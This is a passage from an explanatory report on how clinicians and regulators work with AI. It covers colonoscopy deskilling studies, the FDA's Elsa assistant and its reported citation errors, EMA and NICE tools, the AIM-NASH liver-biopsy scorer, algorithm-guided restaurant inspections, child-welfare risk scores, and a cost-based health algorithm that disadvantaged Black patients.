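PRAIM didn't test whether radiologists became worse at reading without AI. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

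The centres introduced polyp-detecting AI in November and December 2021 as part of a trial, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while endoscopists were getting used to the AI.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Share with at least one adenoma found |
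|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Adenoma detection without AI fell by six percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the number of advanced adenomas found per procedure stayed the same, and endoscopists found six cancers before and eight after, so the adenomas they missed were probably the less dangerous ones.

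The fall has several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of similar length. Busier endoscopists may withdraw the camera faster and miss more, but the study has no data on withdrawal times, as Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

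The patients' median age also fell, from 62 to 59, and endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced when adjusted for sex and for being over or under 60. But the age adjustment was crude, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou thinks some distortion probably remains.

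Chance may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, as often happens when an unusually good period ends. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female endoscopists, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. It's hard to see why AI would deskill women so much more, so the result may depend heavily on a few people or one centre.

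The detection rate in colonoscopies with AI is perhaps the best reason to doubt the deskilling explanation. In randomised trials, AI raised detection by about eight points, but here the rate with AI was lower than the rate before AI was introduced. Either endoscopists had lost so much ability in a few months that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had lowered detection for everyone. A change in patients or workload would explain this at least as well as deskilling.

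If AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have put in less effort on days without it rather than lost a skill built up over decades, and effort should be easier to restore than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for deskilling in endoscopists after they stopped using AI. Their Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

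| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced group while they used it. After they stopped, neither group performed significantly better or worse than before. For the experienced group, the interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely.

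This doesn't refute the Polish result. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. Their measure would also miss a loss confined to polyps smaller than 5 mm. The inexperienced endoscopists were gaining practice throughout, which could hide some harm caused by the AI.

A Japanese study comes closer to the Polish conditions. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre that had AI in half of its rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, where endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas improved and the others stayed about the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this result reassuring but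 notes that the study covered one centre and no beginners, and that the research team included developers of the AI.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, is less reassuring. It points out that endoscopists found larger adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial polyps. That's possible, but patients weren't randomly assigned to rooms with or without AI, and an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a small polyp. The gap is large enough that other explanations, such as differences between the two groups of patients, are worth checking first.

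In an October 2026 review, Sánchez treats deskilling as a weak signal from a single study, done in Poland. That level of confidence seems right, although Sánchez doesn't discuss the Norwegian and Japanese results, which make a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists less likely.

### Trainees who start with AI

People who learn with AI from the start may never learn to do the work without it. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare*, a perspective article, calls this "never-skilling" and attributes it to AI sparing trainees the effort of working out a diagnosis for themselves. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a similar concern from a journal editorial, that AI could become a crutch that hides a trainee's weaknesses until someone takes it away.

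There is little evidence either way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared endoscopists who had trained with AI to others who had trained without it, and reported that those trained with AI later scored better on measures of colonoscopy quality. But the study included only six endoscopists, so ordinary differences in talent could easily explain the result. The inexperienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used the AI, so their results can't show what happens to someone who has never worked without it.

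### Three separate claims about skill

People who warn of deskilling may mean that experts get worse without AI, that the team of expert and AI gets worse, or that the expert becomes a weaker check on the AI. These claims need different evidence, and any one can be true without the others.

A loss of unaided skill matters when the AI is unavailable, or when an expert moves to a hospital without it. Under the AMA's policy, the loss could also disqualify a physician from supervising the AI. The Polish, Norwegian and Japanese studies address this claim.

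The team can still improve while the expert's unaided skill declines, because the AI may add more than the expert loses. The largest study of this question, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), is reassuring. The US Veterans Health Administration put AI devices in 42 randomly selected facilities, where the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma rose from 50.7% to 54.9%. At 97 facilities without the devices, the share fell from 51.8% to 51.1%.

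Endoscopists with high detection rates gained about as much as those with low rates. The researchers didn't know which procedures had used the AI, but in a survey of 124 endoscopists, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies (GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*). A quarter worried about relying on it too much. Dominitz and colleagues say the effect on endoscopists' skill without the AI is still unknown.

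An expert can become a weaker check on the AI even as the team improves. In the invented example where the team scored 90.4%, the expert overrode the AI in half of the 80 cases where only the expert was right and in a fifth of the 180 cases where only the AI was right.

After a year, the expert trusts the AI more, and these shares have fallen to 30% and 5%. The team's accuracy has risen to 91.5% because the expert makes far fewer bad overrides, but the expert now fixes only 24 of the AI's mistakes, down from 40. A hospital that tracked only the team's accuracy would see an improvement, and would discover that the expert was catching fewer mistakes only if the AI started making more of them.

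None of the colonoscopy studies measured this. Doing so would require giving the same clinicians cases in which the AI is known to be wrong, both early and late in their use of it. A falling override rate is not enough evidence, because radiologists who reject fewer of an AI's findings over time may have learned that it is usually right or may have stopped checking.

### Why short experiments miss these effects

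Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate four effects that most experiments mix together. For example, a hypothetical group of radiologists might be right 80% of the time if they had never used AI, 86% when they first used it, 84% with it after a year of daily use, and 76% if they then lost access to it.

| Effect | Comparison | Example |
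|---|---|---|
| Immediate | first use of AI against no AI ever | +6 points |
| Habituation | long use against first use | −2 points |
| Global | long use against no AI ever | +4 points |
| Skilling | AI removed after long use against no AI ever | −4 points |

The global effect, which a hospital needs to know before buying the AI, is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A one-afternoon reader study measures something close to the immediate effect, so in this example it would overstate the benefit and detect no loss of skill.

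A longer experiment doesn't solve the problem if the same people keep switching between working with and without AI. After a year, it might compare 84% with 76% and report an eight-point gain, twice the true benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suspect this has happened in colonoscopy trials. In their own data, turning the AI on seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but both figures were below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. The Veterans study avoids this problem because its comparison facilities didn't have the devices.

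Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in users' behaviour over time. They propose assigning some clinicians to use AI throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. Comparing these groups at the same moment separates the effects of the AI from those of ordinary experience. The Norwegian trial couldn't do this because everyone went through the same three stages.

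Their method assumes that the AI stays the same during the trial, which is often unrealistic. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM. If clinicians' results change after an update, it can be hard to tell whether the difference comes from the clinicians or the AI.

Clinicians don't all come to rely more on AI over time. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used polyp-detecting AI. Early-career endoscopists tended to respond to every alert, while mid-career ones had learned to ignore false alarms. Most late-career endoscopists had stopped using it, though several tried it again every few months to see if it had improved. With so few people, these are only rough patterns, but they suggest that an average could hide that some clinicians increasingly depend on the AI while others increasingly neglect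 it.

### Proposed remedies

The most common proposal is regular practice without AI, which experts called for in response to the Polish study, according to The Decoder. Barkun and colleagues suggest it for endoscopists early in their careers, along with tracking how much clinicians rely on the AI. But after the AI arrived, the Polish endoscopists still did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without it. If AI caused the fall in detection, practising without it almost half the time didn't prevent the fall. The Japanese endoscopists also kept working without AI and didn't decline. Neither study had a group that used AI for every patient, so neither can show whether the practice helped.

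Turning AI off so that endoscopists can practise would also mean missing adenomas in about four more patients out of every 100, if AI helps as much as it did in the Veterans study. Endoscopists might do better to practise spotting polyps on recorded procedures, which could include some where the AI is known to have made a mistake.

Another proposal is to make clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer. This is one form of "cognitive forcing", which Budzyń and colleagues want researchers to study as a protection against deskilling. PRAIM's safety net works this way, since the alert appears only after the radiologist has found nothing wrong. With the normal tag, however, radiologists see the AI's assessment before they open the images. PRAIM tested the two features together and didn't measure unaided skill, so it can't show whether committing first preserves that skill.

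Clinicians who record their own answer before seeing the AI's should at least keep practising on every case, and a hospital could use those answers to notice a decline in skill early. But they may then defend their first answer when the AI is right, as clinicians often did in the experiments where they answered first.

None of these colonoscopy studies assigned some endoscopists to a remedy and others to ordinary use of AI. A direct test would do that for a year or more, then measure how well both groups work without AI and how many of the AI's mistakes they catch.

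## How regulators use AI in their own decisions

Medicines agencies now use AI to search, summarise and draft, while officials still make the decisions, which is close to the division of labour Pitts proposed. Outsiders can't tell whether AI improves the agencies' decisions, because the FDA, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and England's NICE don't appear to have published any data on how accurate their internal AI is or how it affects the quality of their reviews. Better evidence exists on one narrow tool for reading liver biopsies, and on public officials outside medicine who received advice from algorithms.

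### What a medicines reviewer does

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US sends the FDA an application that can run to hundreds of thousands of pages. A team of reviewers divides up the work. Physicians weigh the benefits against the harms, statisticians rerun the main analyses on individual patients' data, and other specialists check the animal studies and the manufacturing. The team questions the company, and a senior official signs the decision.

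The table shows where regulators use AI. The last column draws on the FDA's announcements about Elsa, its AI assistant, and on an interview in PharmaVoice, a trade publication, with Tala Fakhouri, who used to work on AI policy at the agency.

| Step | What officials do | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Planned trials | check that the design is safe and can answer the question | speeds up the reading of protocols |
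| Background | find what the company and the agency said in earlier years | summarises the history of submissions |
| Label | compare the proposed wording with other labels | lists the differences |
| Inspections | choose factories and trial sites, then visit them | suggests which sites to inspect |
| Safety after approval | look for patterns in reports of side effects | summarises the reports |
| Decision | approve, refuse or ask for more evidence | officially nothing |

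Approvals are hard to score as right or wrong, as Woodcock's decision on the Duchenne drug showed. The earlier steps are much easier to score, because anyone with the files can check whether a cited study exists or whether a summary of side effects left out a death. An agency could therefore measure its AI's accuracy on most of these steps without settling how much risk is acceptable in a new drug.

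### Elsa's first months

The FDA launched Elsa for all its staff on 2 June 2025. It is a language model for reading, writing and summarising, and it grew out of an earlier program in the agency's drug centre. Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said one reviewer had told him that a task that used to take two to three days now took six minutes. Makary didn't say how long the reviewer spent checking the result.

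Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, spoke to several officials in Elsa's first week. Two found that it named a former commissioner and a former chief counsel as the current ones because its information ended in April 2024. One reviewer, however, uploaded test reports, asked questions about them, compared them with international standards and found only two minor mistakes when checking the answers.

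More serious complaints followed in July 2025, when three FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had cited nonexistent studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). One said that anything "you don't have time to double-check is unreliable". A reviewer quoted in NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* had stopped using Elsa to draft letters to drug companies because it made up FDA guidance documents. One reference was so believable that colleagues searched the agency's network for the document.

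The agency's replies were inconsistent. A month earlier, its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff work on documents, because it has to give citations. RAPS (2025), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, reports that Walsh then narrowed the claim, saying that Elsa couldn't hallucinate with a document library and forced citations, but that without them it could, like any other language model. After the CNN report, Makary said he had not heard those specific concerns and pointed out that using Elsa was voluntary. The health department, which oversees the FDA, told Engadget that CNN had taken the agency's information out of context and had relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. But it also told NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate", which was why the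 FDA had added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

Even Walsh's narrower claim is too strong. Requiring a model to cite documents from a library makes it much less likely to cite one that doesn't exist, but the model can still misreport what a real document contains. Adam Rodman, a physician at Harvard Medical School, told BioSpace in *FDA's AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* that looking up documents may reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder to spot. A reviewer can discover that a study doesn't exist by searching for it, but has to read the original to notice that a summary has swapped two dose groups.

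These reports come from a handful of mostly anonymous employees, so they can't show how often Elsa was wrong. The good and bad experiences are also compatible, because the satisfied reviewer gave Elsa the documents and checked its answers, while many of the complaints were about references it generated without source documents.

### Elsa 4.0 and HALO

In December 2025 the FDA gave all staff access to AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks. It listed reviews of new products, inspections and checks on completed reviews among the possible uses. The agency said that more than 70% of staff were using Elsa. Nathan Brown, a lawyer who advises drug companies, responded, "I don't know what that means exactly" (Eglovitch, 2025, *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*). The figure could include people who only use Elsa once a month to tidy up an email. Brown also described feedback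 from the agency that made so little sense that a reviewer may not have written it. *FDA Flux* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, called the quality controls "murky".

Elsa 4.0 followed in May 2026. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that by then the FDA had replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini. The new version can analyse numbers, draw charts, produce documents, search the web through a secure channel and turn scanned pages into searchable text. Staff can also build their own agents.

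The larger change was HALO, short for Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data, which merges more than 40 separate systems for applications and submissions into one platform. Before HALO, a reviewer had to find the relevant files and upload them to Elsa in each conversation. The FDA has begun connecting Elsa to HALO so that staff can query the agency's data directly. Athni gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant, who could now use one query to search the company's earlier submissions, the files on similar devices, the trial results and the reports of malfunctions.

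This should save time, but it also removes a check. A reviewer who collects the files by hand knows which ones Elsa has read. When Elsa does the search, the reviewer sees only an answer and some citations, and may never learn of a malfunction report that the search missed. Athni also worries that an error in one answer could spread into later stages of a review. HALO keeps each centre's data separate, so drug reviewers and device reviewers don't automatically see each other's files, as an official explained at a conference panel covered in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026).

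By July 2026, Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer had all left. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that it was unclear who now led or governed the FDA's AI work, although the acting commissioner still called AI a top priority. Since then, the FDA's website has begun calling the technology "super intelligence" under an executive order for all federal agencies. The term suggests more independence from human experts than the agency says it allows.

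### Who checks the output

Elsa displays a notice that it is an assistive tool and that human experts must make all regulatory decisions. With version 4.0, the FDA added that its experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Officials at a legal conference that month called the approach "human in the lead" and said AI makes no regulatory decisions today, though they would not rule it out for the future, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled* (2026).

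The reviewers who save the most time with AI are likely to be those who check its output the least. Suppose Elsa drafts a summary with 60 references, three of them wrong, and saves a reviewer five hours of writing. Checking all 60 at four minutes each takes four hours, which leaves a net saving of one hour. A reviewer who checks only 15 at random saves four hours but will miss, on average, more than two of the three errors.

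The agency also has fewer people to do the checking. FDA's *Net Hiring Data* shows that the drug centre shrank from 6,044 employees to 4,951 in the year to September 2025, a fall of 18%. It lost 1,219 people and gained 126. The centre for vaccines and other biological products fell from 1,373 to 1,149, or 16%, and both centres lost more staff in the following three months. Not all of them were reviewers, and the agency has since tried to rebuild, but it still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

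Reviewers' experience probably matters as much as their number. GAO (2026), Congress's auditor, found that the FDA had trouble recruiting, retaining and training staff even before the cuts. Fakhouri told a panel covered by MedCity News (2026) that an agency adopting new technology needs its experienced staff "because they've seen it all". A reviewer who has read 50 applications for diabetes drugs may notice that a summary omits a side effect common to the class, while a new reviewer may not know to look for it. New reviewers may also take longer to learn if Elsa writes the summaries from the start. Athni raises this risk of deskilling, but no study has yet tested it in medicines reviewers.

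Walsh's defence was that work at the FDA passes through several people, so an error is unlikely to leave the agency. Several readers help if each checks the evidence. If the second and third read only the first reader's AI-assisted summary, they can catch contradictions and odd claims but not a plausible omission.

### What the agencies have published

The FDA's published figures cover use and speed. Walsh said that around 6,000 staff used Elsa each week in its first month. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told Congress in April 2026 that more than 90% of reviewers used AI tools. An official reported that AI handled freedom-of-information requests "85% more efficiently". That could mean that each request takes 85% less time, or that staff complete 85% more requests per hour, which would cut the time per request by only 46%. Either would be a real benefit with about 12,000 requests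 a year, but the figure doesn't show how often the AI released confidential information or withheld information the public had a right to see.

None of these figures measures accuracy. The FDA could measure it by taking finished reviews, asking Elsa to summarise the original files, and counting the errors and omissions. It could also test for augmentation by randomly assigning some reviewers to use Elsa and comparing their work with that of the others. Rodman proposed this kind of benchmark in 2025. The health department's risk categories give little reason to expect one soon. Only two of the nearly 450 AI uses in its latest inventory were in the class that would require stricter risk management, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*.

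### Europe's search tool and NICE's committees

In the European Union, national agencies supply the experts who assess a new medicine, the EMA's committee recommends approval or refusal, and the European Commission takes the formal decision. Scientific Explorer, the EMA's best-documented AI tool for this work, has a narrower use than Elsa. It finds earlier regulatory documents by medicine, disease or keyword, according to EMA's *Artificial intelligence*. It began in March 2024 with the agency's scientific advice to companies. In March 2026 the EMA extended it to documents from first applications for human medicines, including public assessment reports.

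An assessor who wants to know whether the committee has ever accepted a six-month trial for a certain rare disease can use Scientific Explorer to find the earlier cases, but still has to read them. This carries less risk of made-up information than an AI-written summary does. The search can still miss a case, as Elsa's can.

The European network also uses AI for office work, automation and data analysis, according to the EMA's web page of November 2026. Its principles for staff who use language models list inaccurate answers and leaks of confidential data as risks. Under these principles, staff should be careful about what they type in, check the output critically, keep learning how the models work, and know whom to ask when something seems wrong. The advice is sensible and more candid than Walsh's first claim about Elsa. But the EMA, like the FDA, relies on individual assessors to catch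 the errors and hasn't shown how many they catch.

NICE's committees decide whether a treatment is worth its cost to the English health service, after hearing from clinicians, patients and the manufacturer. According to Pink Sheet's *AI In Drug Development*, NICE has said that it wants to rethink these reviews, not just speed them up, and that AI could be used "in the deliberation". For evidence that companies submit, NICE asked in its 2024 position statement that AI augment human involvement and not replace it.

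Whether those two positions are compatible depends on what the AI would do in the meeting. It could point out that the committee accepted weaker evidence for a similar drug last year, and members could look up that case and decide whether it was comparable. If it proposed a verdict, members might anchor on it, and there is no reference standard for whether a drug is worth its price. NICE has described this only as a possibility, so there are no results to assess.

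### AIM-NASH and the liver biopsies

Regulators have asked for and received accuracy data on one AI tool, AIM-NASH, from the company PathAI. It helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH (formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat in the liver leads to inflammation and scarring. The pathologists work for the trial, not the regulator, but their scores help decide whether a drug reaches patients.

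A pathologist looks at a thin slice of liver and gives four scores: fat from 0 to 3, inflammation from 0 to 3, swollen and damaged cells ("ballooning") from 0 to 2, and scarring from 0 to 4. The scores determine who may enter a trial and, after treatment, whether the disease has gone away. Pathologists often disagree about them. In *Suboptimal Reliability of Liver Biopsy Evaluation* (2020), Beth Davison and colleagues reported how three specialists independently read 678 biopsies from 339 patients in one trial. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), their agreement was 0.61 for fat, 0.52 for ballooning, 0.48 for scarring and 0.33 for inflammation. One pathologist had originally judged all of these patients eligible for the trial, but for 46% of them at least one of the three disagreed.

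Random disagreement among pathologists makes an effective drug look weaker. Suppose a drug clears the disease in 30% of patients and a placebo in 10%, a difference of 20 points. If pathologists misjudge one biopsy in five, in either direction, they will report 38% and 26%, a difference of only 12 points. The trial would then need about four times as many patients to detect the benefit with the same reliability.

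AIM-NASH works like this:

1. A laboratory scans the stained slides, and one set of neural networks labels each small area of the image, for example as fat, inflammation or scar tissue.
2. A second set of networks looks at how these areas are arranged and converts the pattern into the same four scores that pathologists use.
3. A pathologist examines the whole slide, along with the AI's scores and its coloured map of the labelled areas.
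4. The pathologist accepts each score or rejects it and gives another.

According to the EMA, developers trained the model on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who had assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials.

The main test is in *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool for scoring of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis*, by Hanna Pulaski, Stephen Harrison and colleagues. Expert pathologists read biopsies with and without the AI, and the researchers compared both sets of readings with an expert consensus. With AI, the pathologists came closer to the consensus on inflammation and ballooning, on whether a patient's disease was active enough to enter a trial, and on whether the disease had gone away. For fat and scarring, readings with AI were no worse than unaided ones, within a margin set in advance. The AI alone also gave more consistent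 scores than pathologists did on repeat readings of the same biopsy.

This is good evidence of augmentation. The comparison with a consensus matters because agreement alone would have proved little. Pathologists who all see the same AI score will agree more often even if the score is wrong. The AI brought no clear gain on scarring, where a gain would be most valuable because scarring is the best predictor of who will later die of liver disease. The reference standard is also still the opinion of pathologists, whose shared mistakes the AI has probably learned.

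In March 2025, AIM-NASH became the first AI method that the EMA's committee accepted. The committee will treat scores from a pathologist using the tool as scientifically valid evidence, and expects trials to get clearer results with fewer patients. The evidence it reviewed compared one pathologist using the tool with the usual consensus of three. In December 2025, the FDA qualified AIM-NASH as its first AI drug development tool. A company can now use it for the stated purpose in any drug programme without showing the FDA again that it is suitable. Neither decision allows AIM-NASH to be used for diagnosing patients in ordinary care or for scoring biopsies without a pathologist.

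Wide adoption also carries a risk, because if every MASH trial uses AIM-NASH, the same mistake could affect every drug. Three pathologists make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. This is one reason to lock the model before a trial begins. The European qualification covers a locked version, and a substantial change would require a new assessment. Elsa, by contrast, went through four versions and a change of underlying model in less than a year.

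### Rules for companies that use AI

AIM-NASH is one of many cases. Fakhouri told a legal conference in December 2025 that the FDA's drug centre had received more than 800 submissions with AI components since 2016, most of them for cancer. Companies use AI to select patients for trials, predict outcomes and monitor safety after approval. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used to discover drugs or write up the application. Fakhouri told the conference that the unclear area is AI used to run trials and factories, which may never appear in an application but is still subject to inspection.

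The guidance sets out seven steps:

1. State the question the model will help answer.
2. Define its context of use, meaning what exactly the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model can be trusted for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough.

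Risk in the third step depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one example from the guidance, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model predicts which trial participants are at low risk and can go home without a day of monitoring in hospital. The risk is high because the model alone decides and a mistake could kill someone. In a second example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug, but the factory also measures samples independently before release, so the model has less influence and the company needs less proof.

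By the same reasoning, human oversight reduces the model's influence when the reviewer brings other evidence, but hardly reduces it when the reviewer only reads the model's answer and approves it, whatever their official role.

The EMA's reflection paper, which its committees adopted in September 2024, also ties the amount of proof to the risk. It is strict about the large trials used to decide whether to approve a medicine. Companies should lock the model before anyone finds out which patients received the drug, and the model must not keep learning during the trial. Otherwise companies could adjust it, even unintentionally, until the drug looked good.

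In January 2026 the two agencies issued ten joint principles for AI in the development and monitoring of medicines. They include human-centred design, a clear context of use, documented data and continued monitoring. Another is to test the complete system, including how people and the AI interact. This is the right thing to measure because clinicians in experiments often failed to use accurate advice. The principles cover evidence about medicines, so they don't require the FDA to test how well its own reviewers work with Elsa, but the same reasons for testing apply.

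### Restaurant inspectors in Boston

The FDA also uses AI to choose factories for inspection. In a pilot that began in April 2026, an AI risk analysis picks low-risk sites for one-day visits, which inspectors can extend if they find something worrying. Sidley's *FDA’s Elsa at Eleven Months* reports that the agency had made more than 40 of these visits by May and that most led to no further action. This doesn't show that the AI chose well, because most factories might have passed anyway and a shorter visit finds fewer problems. A fair test would give some of the chosen sites a full inspection.

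Hyunjin Kim, Edward Glaeser, Andrew Hillis, Scott Kominers and Michael Luca describe a pilot in Boston in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (2024). The city's restaurant inspectors received algorithmic rankings of restaurants by their likely number of violations. The pilot used two algorithms, one much simpler than the other, and both predicted violations substantially better than the inspectors' usual way of choosing which restaurants to inspect.

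The inspectors' decisions didn't improve. Inspectors were free to depart from the algorithms' rankings and often did, but the restaurants they chose instead were not worse offenders. Some of these overrides served other aims of the department. An inspector might reasonably prefer a nearby restaurant to one across town, or one that nobody had visited for a long time. But these aims explain only some of the overrides, and the department lost the gain in accuracy that the algorithms had offered. All 55 inspection departments that the researchers interviewed left inspectors considerable freedom, including those that had tried rankings.

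Boston's experience is a reason to limit inspectors' discretion over which restaurants they visit, but not over what they do there. An inspector choosing from a list at the office usually knows little about a kitchen's current state beyond what the data show. A department could add travel time and overdue visits to the ranking, so inspectors don't have to override it for those reasons, and ask them to record why they depart from it. It could also let inspectors choose a fixed share of visits themselves and compare the results with those from ranked visits. The evidence comes from one pilot in one city, where the inspectors themselves recorded the violations, so other departments should test such changes before relying on them.

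### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners decide whether the county should investigate phone reports that a child may be in danger. Since 2016, screeners have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which an algorithm calculates from public records about the family. For the highest scores, the county investigates by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

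For a time, a technical fault fed wrong data into the algorithm, so some of the scores shown to screeners were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the screener had seen. Screeners' decisions changed after the algorithm was introduced, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

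This is rare evidence from real decisions that experts can tell when an algorithm is mistaken. In the notation used for clinical teams, h was higher than k. Screeners had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so a low score next to a long history of serious reports would have looked odd. They still followed some of the wrong scores. The correct score is also only a prediction, so decisions closer to it don't prove that the children were safer.

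A later study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, found another benefit by comparing four years of screeners' decisions with what the algorithm alone would have done. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated was 9% with the screeners and would have been 20% with the algorithm alone. The screeners' effect on accuracy was less clear.

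Allegheny County's experience supports letting officials override an algorithm when they have information it lacks or can see the records it used. The county also made it harder to dismiss a high score than to investigate a low one, because missing a child in danger is the worse mistake. In the FDA's one-day inspections, inspectors can likewise always add scrutiny to a site the AI rates as safe.

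A medicines reviewer who opens the trial report can notice when Elsa's summary leaves out patients who dropped out, much as a screener could notice that a score didn't fit the family's records. A reviewer who has time only for the summary is more like the Boston inspector choosing from a list, free to disagree but with little basis for doing so. As reviewers rely on Elsa for more of the reading, an agency that wants their overrides to be useful will need to protect their time with the original documents.

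## Human work in building, testing and monitoring the models

People do much of their work on AI models before and after individual decisions. Someone has to choose what a model predicts, supply the examples it learns from, judge whether it is good enough to use, and notice if it gets worse. Supporters of augmented intelligence often argue that this work will still need people even if AI becomes better at making the decisions. Several well-documented failures partly support this argument, but in most of them people also made the original mistake, and AI is now taking over some of the checking.

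### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to pick the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product with the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. It went wrong like this:

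1. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but medical records contain no single number for need.
2. The developers used the next year's medical costs as a stand-in, because insurers record costs reliably and sicker patients usually cost more.
3. The model learned to predict costs from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. It did this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995.
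4. However, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because poverty, distrust and discrimination reduced the care they received.
5. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

This model would have passed an ordinary accuracy test because it predicted costs well. To find the fault, someone had to question whether cost was the right thing to predict, and they needed health records to check. Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

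| Model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

When a patient's score was above average, the hospital's software prompted the patient's own doctor to consider enrolling them in the programme. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who joined, but the doctors' case-by-case judgement seems to have corrected very little.

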